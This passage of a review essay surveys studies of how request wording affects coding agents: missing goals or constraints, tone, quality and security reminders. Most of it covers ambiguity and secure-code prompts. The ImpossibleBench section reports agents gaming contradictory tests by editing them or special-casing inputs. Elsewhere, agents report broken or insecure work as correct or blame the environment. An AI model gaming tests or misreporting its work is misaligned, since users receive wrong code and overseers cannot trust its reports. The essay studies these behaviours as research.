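In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate three things a request can leave out. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the inputs and sources to use (a narrower meaning than in the rest of this text), and the constraints are rules about what the agent may do. For each of 48 command-line tasks, which include file administration and reports as well as programming, they wrote a full version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The figures below are percentages of runs.

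| Request | Task completed | Constraints kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

On average, completion fell by 57.2 points when the goal was ambiguous or missing. Part of that drop came from the experiment's design, because nobody answered when an agent stopped to ask a question, and the run counted as incomplete. Gaps in the context also lowered completion and raised token use by about 66,600 per run, from a baseline of 106,900. One likely reason for the increase is that agents searched for and compared possible sources.

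When the request left out constraints, agents finished as often as they did with the full request, but every finished run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned. A user who checked only the result would see nothing wrong. In one task, an agent could set the correct permissions on a folder and still fail because it had opened a forbidden profile or credential file. This measure is related to security, but it covers the agent's actions rather than whether its code can resist an attack.

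The zero looks worse than it is because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave agents tools that reached protected information, then judged them by rules they had not seen. Users would expect an agent to stay away from passwords without a reminder, but nobody could guess that an ordinary-looking profile was off limits. The result is therefore better evidence that missing constraints are hard to notice than that models are careless. An agent can tell when it doesn't know what to produce, but nothing prompts it to look for a rule it has never heard of.

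### Asking the user

Huang and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate how much asking questions could help. In every run where the agent asked for information, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. This assumes that the user answers completely and that the agent uses the answer as well as if it had been in the original request. Even so, the share of runs that completed the task within the rules rose only from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from 0% to 3.2% when a constraint was missing. Agents seldom asked for information, doing so in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw, so the software around the model also affects how often they ask.

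In earlier work, *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reported that the 2024 model GPT-4o solved 89.02% of short programming exercises after clarification and 8.94% without it. Agents now take on whole projects, where more details are missing and a user is less likely to have thought of them all.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested this with 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each original job had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a second model that knows the full requirements. A third model checks the client's replies for accuracy. When the agent has no more questions, it writes the software without further help, and a task counts as solved only if the result passes every acceptance test. The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions, with these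 percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | No questions | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The client's answers raised one model's success rate by 43 points and the other's by 34, which is 62.3% and 51.5% of the gain from having the full requirements. Across all nine models, the share of tasks solved after asking the client questions ranged from 39% to 67%, with GPT-6 Astra highest. For the two models in the table, having the missing information made a much larger difference than the choice of model, but even with the full requirements they failed to solve at least a quarter of the projects.

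The starting scores are low partly because the tests call the software in a fixed way and expect fixed inputs and outputs, so a sensible program with a different command can fail. The instructions also told the agents to ask about such details, so *SWE-Clar* shows how well agents question a client when told to, but not whether they would think to ask on their own.

Agents also sometimes misunderstand the answers they get. In a separate copy of each session, the agents answered 512 questions about what the client wanted. They incorrectly described 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained during the conversation, depending on the model. Their code passed the matching tests 86.3% to 91.3% of the time when they described a requirement correctly, compared with 33.9% to 68.4% when they described it incorrectly.

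In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt 480 open-source projects from vague descriptions and could question a simulated user. The questions closed only part of the gap to a full specification, and agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not reliably pass more tests. Peng and colleagues think the main difficulty is retaining the answers and turning them into a coherent program.

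Questions also take up the user's time, and users can't answer all of them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues called a question answerable if the full version of the issue contained the answer and the shortened version did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see, such as the web address in an error message. Unanswerable ones often asked about the program's internal state, such as which part of its error handling had failed. The researchers trained a small model to prefer questions that were answerable and likely to help. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue, against 5.1 for GPT-5, and the coding agent solved about as many problems with its help as with GPT-5's. Real users may know more or less than their bug reports contain, so the reduction in questions could be larger or smaller in practice.

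## Whether tone or a request for better code improves the result

The requests in the previous section gave the agent different facts, but requests can also differ only in manner. A user who wants `order_total` can ask politely, threaten the agent or add "write clean, maintainable code", but none of this specifies where the project keeps its tax rates. If code is often bad because nobody prompted for anything better, as Palmer suggests, such additions should help anyway. Researchers can test this by keeping the task fixed and changing only the words around it.

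### Flattery, favours and threats

Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, took their wording from organisational psychology's catalogue of tactics people use to get things done at work. They turned seven tactics into short texts to place before a programming task. One text praised the model's skill, another asked for help as a friend, and others promised credit or cited official policy. The pressure text said that the model must complete the task, that the user would be watching, and that poor work would have "very negative consequences". There were nine conditions in total, including a second version of the pressure text and a neutral text that only asked for a solution.

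The researchers ran them on five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), including four from the Llama family. The models wrote about 123,000 programs for contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and nearly 57,000 patches for SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the significant differences between conditions. The numbers in brackets are the largest effect sizes in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

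| Measure | Contest problems | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Lower under pressure (0.25) | No effect of tactic |
| Bandit security warnings | More under pressure (0.30) | No effect of tactic |
| Share of comments | Lower under pressure or a promise of credit, higher when citing policy (0.28) | No effect of tactic |
| Maintainability index | Lower with a promise of credit (0.20) | No effect of tactic |
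| Complexity | No effect of tactic | No effect of tactic |
| Length of code | No effect of tactic | Longer under pressure (0.21) |

No tactic made the code more correct than the neutral text did. On the contest problems, the choice of tactic explained 1.5% of the variance in correctness and 2% of the variance in security warnings, after removing the variance explained by the other factors. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of model explained 11% of the variance in correctness. Deaconu and colleagues advise developers to avoid threats but to prioritize choosing a good model.

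The researchers explain the effect through the models' training text, where commands and threats may often come before short, task-focused answers, and formal language before well-documented ones. A model that has learned these associations would write hastier code after a threat, even if it didn't understand the threat. However, they also expected the effects to show up mainly in things like length and comments, and less where a test suite enforces correctness. Comments did change on the contest problems, but so did correctness, and the more open-ended repairs in SWE-bench Verified hardly changed. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

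Noise may have hidden small effects on SWE-bench Verified, where measurements changed by 27% on average between repeated runs, compared with 1% on the contest problems. The significance tests used only the first run. The security result is also weaker than it sounds, because the difference was in Bandit's low-severity warnings and contest programs don't face attackers. Each model answered in a single response, without tools, so the experiment did not test agents that can run their code and fix their mistakes.

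Single examples prove little here, as one pair of programs shows. The task was to break a string into dictionary words with as few characters as possible left over. Llama 3.1 wrote a well-documented function after the neutral text and a terse one after the pressure text, and Deaconu and colleagues present the first as correct and the second as wrong. The second is badly wrong, but the first, as printed, also fails on some inputs. For the string `abcd` and the words `abc` and `cd`, it returns 2, although using `abc` leaves only one character over.

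### Asking for good code once

Kadam tested a request for quality in a re-evaluation of ten techniques for improving code, run on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. One technique added an instruction that named the kind of quality to aim for. Five others had the model plan first, criticise its own work, consult a second model acting as reviewer, read style guides and examples of secure code, or fix problems that static analysers reported. Three more trained the Gemma models further. The tenth, best-of-n sampling, generated several solutions and kept the one a scoring rule ranked highest.

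In a single call, the quality instruction made maintainability worse, as measured by SonarQube. Code from all four models had 4.0 to 7.1 more issues per thousand lines with the instruction than without it, up from a baseline of 21 to 29. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer, so each contained more issues in total. Asking for a plan first also raised the issue count on all four models.

Other measures barely changed. In almost every comparison, the change in cognitive complexity, a score that rises with nesting and breaks in a program's flow, was within the range of chance. A language model acting as judge gave a few of the prompted programs higher marks, by at most 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but a second judge from another company did not confirm the difference. The instruction didn't make any model's programs more efficient, even with four attempts to choose from, and it lowered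 the efficiency score of one Gemma model.

The maintainability tasks came from benchmarks whose prompts already contained a specific requirement, such as a rule about naming, comments or function length, and every condition kept that requirement. The experiment therefore shows only that a further instruction about quality added nothing useful to a specific one. A user whose request doesn't mention quality might see a different effect.

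The literature that Kadam reviewed is mixed. In the CodePromptEval benchmark, asking the model to act as a developer who "follows best coding practices for maintainability" reduced style problems and complexity but also slightly reduced correctness. Worked examples raised correctness but added style problems. In RACE, a benchmark that states its requirements in the prompt, almost no model could write correct code that met five requirements at once.

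### Why the number of attempts matters

Many techniques look much better in their original papers than in this re-evaluation, mainly because they call the model more often than the baseline does. A method that drafts, criticises and rewrites a program may need four calls, while the baseline gets one, so the comparison changes both the method and the number of chances to produce good code.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a model's programs contain 10 issues and the other half contain 30, so one attempt has 20 issues on average. If the user generates four programs and keeps the one with the fewest issues, the result has 30 issues only if all four do, a 1 in 16 chance. The average falls to 10 × 15/16 + 30 × 1/16 = 11.25. This improvement comes entirely from choosing among the programs, because the model and the request haven't changed.

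Now suppose that adding "write high-quality code" makes the model slightly worse, so that 60% of its programs have 30 issues. In a single attempt, the average rises from 20 to 22. With four attempts, all four have 30 issues 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and the cleanest averages 12.6. Comparing this with a single ordinary attempt would suggest that the instruction cut issues from 20 to 12.6, but when both requests get four attempts, the instruction raises them from 11.25 to 12.6.

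Kadam's results follow this pattern. The table shows maintainability issues per thousand lines. For both of the last two columns, the same rule was used to pick the best of four programs.

| Model | One attempt, no added instruction | Best of four, quality instruction | Best of four, no added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 27.1 | 21.8 |
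| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 24.7 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 28.4 | 20.7 |

The instruction seems to help on every model when compared with one attempt without it, but it hurts on every model when compared with four. When sampling without the instruction, Kadam used a higher temperature for the open models, which could have given best-of-n more varied outputs to choose from. Kadam repeated the sampling at the lower temperature, and the conclusions held.

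A more serious objection is that best-of-n had an unfair advantage on SonarQube's count. It discards programs that fail the examples in the task description, then prefers those with the fewest findings from three analysers, and SonarQube's count includes those analysers' reports. Kadam therefore also compared the techniques on four measures that best-of-n does not use to choose programs: cognitive complexity, a judge's score, and the correct-and-secure rates on two benchmarks. With four models, this gave 16 comparisons per technique. The quality instruction beat best-of-n in none of them and was clearly worse in nine. Planning, self-criticism, the reviewer and the retrieved guides each beat best-of-n in at most three.

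People saw smaller differences. Kadam and an engineer at the same company rated a sample of 440 programs without knowing which technique had produced each one. They rated every technique within 0.19 points of best-of-n on a five-point scale, a gap that could be due to chance. These techniques therefore produce code about as good as resampling does, and resampling is simpler for a team that already runs an analyser.

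Sending the findings back to the model for repair and training the model further both beat best-of-n on the analysers' counts. On all four models, repair removed more than 60% of the maintainability issues that a single attempt contained. But the judge rated the repaired code lower than best-of-n's on every model, and the gains mostly did not extend to complexity or to the correct-and-secure rates. A team that has to satisfy a particular analyser can use the repair loop, but the code may not be easier to work with.

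The repair loop also seemed to reduce correctness. On HumanEval+, an older set of short exercises, it lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.9 points compared with a single attempt, even though it kept a revision only if the visible tests passed. But on contest problems published after all the models were trained, no technique changed correctness by more than chance would. Models have probably seen HumanEval+ in training, and the two models that lost most already solved about 96% of it, so they had little room to improve.

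### Sixty-six techniques against resampling

The ten techniques represented families of methods, so Kadam also ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Kadam chose the most cited methods from each family and the recent ones with the largest reported gains. Of the 52 reimplementations that Kadam could check against a number in the original paper, 48 came within 5% of it.

Of the 66 techniques, 51 improved on a single attempt on every measure of the kind of quality they targeted. Only CodeChain beat best-of-n with about four calls on its main measure by more than chance variation, while 22 did worse and 43 were too close to separate. With 66 comparisons, about two would look better by luck alone, so CodeChain's result is not good evidence that it works. Best-of-n used fewer calls than some techniques and more than others, so Kadam also compared each family with a version of best-of-n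 that used a similar number of calls. This changed little. Without accounting for chance, 16 techniques had a higher average than the four-call version on every target measure, and 19 had a higher average than the matched version.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number of calls. All 22 techniques aimed at efficiency reduced programs' running time, but only 9 reduced the number of processor instructions, a far less noisy measure. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 reduced the warnings from a rule-based detector relative to best-of-n, but only 6 raised the rate of code that was both correct and secure. Published studies report that 76% of the techniques they test improve the quality they target, and most of these studies use the easier comparison.

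Results from one mid-sized open model don't establish how these methods perform on other models. The tests also mostly covered single functions, where resampling is quick. Generating four versions of a large repository change is slower and requires trusting the rule that selects one.

### Thirteen current models

Kadam extended the tests from four models to thirteen, adding GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and seven open-weight models. On all nine added models, best-of-four left fewer maintainability issues than the quality instruction did.

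Differences between the models were large and consistent. Models that solved more of the recent contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues in a single attempt (correlation −0.96, R² 0.92). The correlation with the main efficiency score was only 0.22 (R² 0.05). Stronger models write cleaner and safer code without being asked, but not noticeably faster code. The thirteen models range from small open ones that solve under a quarter of these problems to closed ones that solve more than two thirds. A range this wide inflates the correlation, which could be much weaker among the strongest models alone.

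One attempt by a stronger model can be about as good as the best of several by a weaker one. Claude Opus 5.5 produced 21.4 issues per thousand lines in one attempt, about as many as gpt-oss-120b had in the best of four. But even the strongest models do much worse on security than on functionality. On SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real repositories, the closed and leading open-weight models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

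The thirteen models also worked as agents on DeepSWE, which measures correctness on 113 long programming tasks in real repositories. Kadam compared one ordinary run with the best-ranked of four runs that had a quality instruction in the task prompt. The share of tasks solved changed by less than three points for eleven models, while Kimi K3 gained 5.3 points and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 3.4. For the four original models, chance could produce differences of 4.5 to 6.7 points, so an instruction to write good code probably has little effect on an agent's correctness.

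### Asking for improvement again and again

Users often ask again for better code when the first result disappoints them. In *The highest quality codebase*, Gricha (2025) repeatedly told a coding agent to "improve codebase quality", and the code grew much larger. "Improve" has no finishing point, so an agent given the instruction again can always find something more to add, and each addition can look like an improvement on its own. This is one practitioner's experiment, and it mainly shows growth in size, which is a rough sign of poor maintainability.

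A programmer commenting on the post on the forum Hacker News noticed a similar limit in single requests. Claude often found the cause of a specific error message faster than the programmer could, but when asked what could be improved, it struggled to go beyond what a linter (a simple style checker) would suggest. It also recommended a library that the programmer had already rejected, and it could explain the library's drawback once the programmer named it.

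Controlled experiments also suggest that repeatedly asking a model to improve code can make it less secure. Kadam cites one in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, repeatedly revised ten C and Java programs that were secure at the start. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. Checking each revision with a static analyser doesn't necessarily prevent this. In another study that Kadam cites, requiring revisions to pass such a check increased the rate of hidden damage from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules didn't detect when the model deleted defensive code. Revision works better when the model gets evidence it didn't write itself, such as a failing test or a measurement of where the program spends its time.

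### Wording that settles a conflict

Some changes of wording have very large effects. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, studied agents that face tests which contradict the request. In the version where they varied the wording most, the tests also contradict each other. For `order_total`, one test would expect 119 for Ada's German order and another would expect 120. A function can pass both only by cheating, for example by counting how often it has been called and changing its answer the second time. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent games the tests.

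The researchers wrote four requests for the same tasks. The loosest told the model to implement the specification and pass all tests, and the next left out the instruction to pass the tests. The third asked the model to look for flawed tests and explain them, and said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing the tests. The strictest told it to stop if the tests contradicted the specification and not to shape the code around them.

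With either of the two loose requests, GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models from 2025, gamed the tests in more than 85% of attempts. With the strictest request, GPT-5 did so in 1% of attempts and o3 in 33%. On the original, solvable problems, the models solved about as many with each of the four requests, with no significant difference.

This effect is larger than that of any tactic or plea for quality, but it doesn't come from tone. The strict request has a rule for what to do when the tests and the specification disagree, and the loose ones don't. A developer on a team would know whom to ask, but the model has only the text, and repeated test failures give it a reason to find some way to make the tests pass.

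Emphasis alone had much less effect. All four requests ended with "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The agents had a similar warning on the harder tasks built from SWE-bench, yet when Claude models gamed contradictory tests, they mainly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including writing special cases for the exact inputs in the tests. Such special cases obey the warning but still give the user wrong code.

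The wording also mattered less on those harder tasks. Replacing a loose request with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate of gaming from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent submit a fixed phrase to flag the task for a human and end the run. With this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

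Restricting access to the tests also reduced gaming. Hiding the tests brought it close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had lost a useful source of information. Making the test files read-only restored their success on ordinary tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. The agents could still use special cases and the other tricks.

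## Whether asking for secure code produces it

In the experiments on wording, a general request for quality had little effect, while a rule for one specific conflict had a large one. A request for secure code falls somewhere between the two. It gives the agent no facts about the task, but it names a kind of flaw that programmers have standard ways to fix, such as the placeholder in the query of `order_total`. Because it names such a flaw and takes the user only one sentence to write, Palmer's argument should hold for this request if it holds for any.

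### One added sentence

For the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues made 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They made three tasks from each vulnerability by deleting the function around it, whole files or a larger part of the project. The agent rewrites the missing code from a specification of what it should do, and hidden tests check whether the program works and whether it resists attacks. When the task didn't mention security, six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%.

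The researchers then ran four of the models again with an added sentence asking for code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The figures are percentages of the 450 tasks.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, reminder | Working, no reminder | Working, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 46.2 | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 38.2 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
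| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 37.6 | 89.3 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 19.1 | 73.6 | 70.4 |

Three models gained between 15.6 and 21.5 points and lost almost no working code. Each model had one attempt per task with and without the reminder, so the gains don't come from extra attempts, unlike those of many techniques that Kadam re-evaluated. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 208 tasks securely, more than the 198 that the six models combined had solved without it. Even with the reminder, every model failed to produce code that was both working and secure for more than half of the tasks.

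DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly responded to the reminder. Security experts audited 20 of its failed attempts from the main run and found that it wrote checks that validated nothing and tended to blame the environment when a build failed. A reminder probably can't fix either problem. None of these rates describes ordinary programming, because Wu and colleagues chose features that developers had already got wrong once, and favoured large fixes in large projects.

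The gains were also uneven across kinds of weakness. The middle column below averages the three models that responded, using their separate rates.

| Weakness | Working and secure, no reminder (%) | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (reading or writing outside the intended memory) | 35 | about 50% |
| Path and file handling (reaching files outside the intended folder) | 25 | about 50% |
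| Deserialization (turning untrusted data into live objects) | 19 | about 50% |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server fetch an address the attacker picks) | 3 | still near the bottom |
| Information exposure (revealing data that should stay private) | 0 | still near the bottom |

Two of the tasks help to explain the difference. In one, the agent rebuilds a service that imports settings from uploaded YAML text files. The YAML library's default parser creates whatever objects a file names, so a hostile file can make the server write to its own disk. Kimi K3 used the default parser, and none of the 33 checks it wrote for the service included a hostile file. The library also has a safe parser, which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used, so an agent with security in mind has an obvious line to change.

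The other task is nine lines of configuration code with a field for a password. The program prints its configuration in its logs and in reports that users publish. All six models set the password field to print like the settings around it, and none of them remarked that the value was a password. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the values appeared in the output and reported this as correct. The safe version needs different labels on two fields, and nothing in the neighbouring code indicates this.

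Wu and colleagues conclude that agents add protections that are part of careful coding anyway, such as a bounds check, and miss policies that can't be inferred from the code, such as which data a response may reveal. That is fair for access rules that only the owner knows, but too generous to the model in this task. The field was called "password", and no user has to explain that passwords shouldn't appear in published reports. The model had that information in its context but didn't connect it to where the output would go.

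### Naming the weakness

A user with some expertise could go further and name the specific vulnerability to avoid. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SusVibes, their benchmark of 186 feature requests for open-source Python projects, each for a feature that a human programmer once implemented with a vulnerability. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, three kinds of reminder. The general reminder was to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". In the second condition, the agent also chose the most relevant weaknesses from a standard list before it started. In the third, the researchers named the exact weakness that the tests would check.

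Farinha reports a similar comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, published by BaxBench, that includes a run with no reminder. The table shows the two comparisons side by side, in percentages. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Benchmark and reminder | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, general | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| SusVibes, agent's own list | 50.0 | 14.5 | 29 |
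| SusVibes, exact weakness | 55.4 | 15.1 | 27 |
| BaxBench, none | 86.2 | 56.1 | 65 |
| BaxBench, general | 84.7 | 66.1 | 78 |
| BaxBench, exact weaknesses | 80.9 | 68.6 | 85 |

On BaxBench, a general reminder to write secure code added 10 points, compared with 12.5 for one that named the exact weakness. On SusVibes, naming the exact weakness added about 3 points over the general reminder, or six more tasks out of 186. All the main SusVibes runs included the general reminder, so the 11.8% result already reflects it and the experiment can't show its effect.

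An exact warning helps little. It names only a category of weakness, and the agent still has to work out where that weakness applies. One SusVibes task asks for Django's password-checking function. The safe version takes about as long when an account has no usable password as when it has one. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could tell from the response time which usernames exist.

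When the agent made its own list of weaknesses, it picked 7.2 per task on average, although the tests usually checked for one. The list included the tested weakness 67% of the time for secure solutions and 56% of the time for solutions that worked but were insecure. So the agent often left the tested weakness off its list, and often wrote code with that weakness even after listing it.

Newer models have overtaken the SusVibes scores. The security company Endor Labs ranks agents on a 200-task extension of the benchmark, and its *AI Code Security Benchmark* gives Claude Sonnet 4 55.3% for working code and 7.8% for code that is also secure. At first, better models raised only the score for working code. *Agent Security League* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness Cursor reached 84.4% working and still 7.8% secure. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* gives 19.6% secure for Sonnet 5 in Claude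 Code and 29% for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor, and *Fable 5.1 Takes the Top Spot* has a still newer model leading on both measures. Zhao and colleagues' finding that most working solutions are insecure therefore still holds at least through Fable 5, though their figures no longer describe current agents. The ranking compares agents rather than security reminders, so it doesn't update the comparison in the table.

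### "Ready for production"

Most people who build software by chatting with an agent will never name a security weakness in their requests, though they might say that the app has to be ready for real users. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* audited 200 publicly deployed applications that agents had written and found 1,186 vulnerabilities. It traced 658 of these to security rules that nobody had stated, such as validating input before using it, and only nine to an insecure instruction from the user. The audit could count such instructions only if they survived in the project's files or comments.

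They then replayed 70 of the flaws. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back. They ran eight setups three times each. The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra with a short request like one a non-expert would write.

| Change to the baseline | Flaw returned, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
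| "Ready for production" added | 23 (11.0%) |
| Security-hardening guide added to the harness | 25 (11.9%) |
| "Write well-structured code" added | 48 (22.9%) |
| "Review your changes" added | 50 (23.8%) |
| Detailed technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

The production prompt worked best on unstated rules, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs instead of 16. Where the original user had given an insecure instruction, the flaw returned in 3 of 12 runs instead of 1. The researchers suggest that the prompt leads the agent to meet requirements the user omitted but doesn't override the user's explicit instructions.

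That explanation makes sense. If a request doesn't mention escaping text before showing it on a web page, the agent can still do it, and "ready for production" gives it a reason to. But one project's CLAUDE.md included an instruction to store an OpenAI access key in the code and protect it by shifting its letters, a cipher that anyone can undo. Adding "ready for production" to a request doesn't cancel that instruction, and an agent could even take it as a reason to follow the instruction more thoroughly.

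The fall is much better established than the rise. The rise, from 1 flaw to 3, rests on only four flaws, and if the prompt had no effect, a split at least that uneven would turn up more than half the time. The baseline's single flaw also looks unusually low. Five of the other setups, including a stronger model and the request for well-structured code, produced between 3 and 8 flaws in their 12 runs, and only the hardening guide produced fewer than the baseline. The evidence shows that a production prompt doesn't reliably protect a user from a bad instruction, but it doesn't show that the prompt makes things worse.

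The large rise under detailed technical instructions is much better supported, at 96 runs against 54. Judging by the agents' logs, the researchers thought the agents followed the details literally and relied less on their own judgement. In the experiments on bug reports, extra information usually helped because it was true and narrowed the search. But technical detail about how to build a feature can include a bad design, and a user without security training can't tell.

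The study recorded whether each flaw returned, but not how often the requested feature worked. An agent that leaves a feature unfinished may never write the part that would contain the flaw, so a low count of flaws could partly reflect incomplete work.

### Why the share of working code can mislead

Farinha tested written security requirements on BaxBench's 28 server programs. For each program, an agent used his tool to pick the applicable requirements from his manual, without seeing the tests. The requirements included limiting field length and rejecting unexpected fields. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote each program in one response.

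| Added to the request | Working | Working but insecure | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 9 | 17 | 65% |
| Written requirements | 21 | 3 | 18 | 86% |
| Exact weaknesses named | 27 | 4 | 23 | 85% |

Written requirements produced only one more working and secure program than the plain request did, while naming the weaknesses produced six more. The share of working programs that were secure, shown in the last column, was as high with written requirements as with knowing the tests in advance, but it rose mainly because five fewer programs worked. A method that left only one working program would score 100% if that program was secure. The two groups of working programs also cover different tasks, so their shares are not directly comparable.

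When security is counted over all tasks, whether or not the code works, broken programs count as secure. On DualGauge, a benchmark of short Python tasks, Farinha's requirements raised the number of programs that passed every security test from 26 to 46 of 59. A language model judged those tests, and it passed two programs that had not run. The number that passed every functional test fell from 25 to 20. The number that passed all tests of both kinds rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

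The correct-and-secure rate avoids both problems, but it depends on fair functional tests. Of the six BaxBench programs that failed only with the requirements, two had plain coding errors and four were stricter than the tests allowed. One of the four would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters, and another required a password of at least eight characters where the test used `pass1`. Farinha later replaced such values with ones that follow published standards and retested programs that an agent had written in a separate run. With the web framework FastAPI, the score was then 20 with the requirements and 17 without, and with Flask it was 19 in both conditions. He chose the new values after seeing the results, so this evidence is only suggestive.

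Some of the strictness would also annoy real users. One login page rejected people because the request included their name along with their email address and password.

With only 28 programs, the trial had about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 points, the gain from exact reminders in BaxBench's own results. It therefore can't rule out that written requirements increase the number of working and secure programs, but it does show that the jump from 65% to 86% is not evidence of such an increase.

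### Did the user forget, or did the model fail to act?

Farinha takes a successful security reminder as a sign that the original request was incomplete. Wu and colleagues wrote their reminder to test whether the flaws disappear once the user mentions security. Because some flaws remained, they concluded that current models still lack secure-coding knowledge.

Telling a model to "be secure" does not supply a missing fact, as telling it about the 5-euro fee on refunds does, and practically every user would agree to the instruction if asked. The gain of 15 to 21 points therefore mostly reflects a fault in the models, which could already write many of the safe versions but did not do so by default.

 

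In the replay experiment, the agent acknowledged the risk in its log in 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, and it often added a warning or a comment instead of a fix. One of the deployed applications had a sign-in route that looked up the email address and let the person in. A comment in the code said password checking would come later, but it was never added. In the other 344 runs, the agent's log didn't mention the risk, though the models may still have known about it.

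Agents seem to write insecure code in large part because they don't consider the security risks. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared how two models worked on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen 3.5 35B, the less secure model, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test for the hidden risk. The researchers then trained Qwen to look for such risks and tested it, without hints, on 78 tasks involving types of weakness absent from its training. The best trained version solved 15 tasks securely, up from 6 before training. It also produced working code for 30 tasks, up from 16, so part of the security gain came from better programming in general. The user's requests were the same before and after training.

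Users most clearly share the blame for insecure code when their technical instructions are unsafe, or when they leave out a decision the agent needs, such as whether a purchasing manager may see other people's order totals. A general reminder about security doesn't supply that decision, but a sentence stating the rule would. Farinha's argument for stating requirements is strongest in these cases, and for applications where the right level of strictness depends on how much harm a breach would do.

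For everything else, the user doesn't have to be the one who asks for secure code. In the replay experiment, the request was the same short one as in the baseline, but adding the security-hardening guide cut returning flaws from 25.7% to 11.9%, nearly as much as the production prompt did. Whoever sets up the harness can add such a guide once for all its users.

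## Whether repository instruction files help

A team can also put standing guidance in its project's instruction file, and Kyle and Osmani expect a short file based on past failures to prevent new failures. In most experiments, agents follow much of an accurate file's guidance but don't solve more tasks because of it. (Files that are out of date or contradict the code are a separate problem.) However, these experiments mainly measure correctness, and much of what teams write in the files concerns something else.

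### Commands, conventions and overviews

An invented AGENTS.md for the project that contains `order_total` might look like this:

```
Commands
- Install the dependencies with `uv sync`.
- Test one file with `uv run pytest tests/test_orders.py`.
- The full test suite takes 25 minutes. Run it once, at the end.
```

Conventions
- Tax rates belong in billing/tax_rates.py and nowhere else.
- Pass user input to queries as parameters.

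Overview
- orders/ calculates totals and refunds.
- billing/ creates invoices.
- web/ holds the pages that customers see.
```

The commands save the agent from working out how to run the project (`uv` installs Python packages and runs programs with them). The conventions record choices that a new programmer would otherwise learn from colleagues. The overview describes folders that the agent could also find by listing them.

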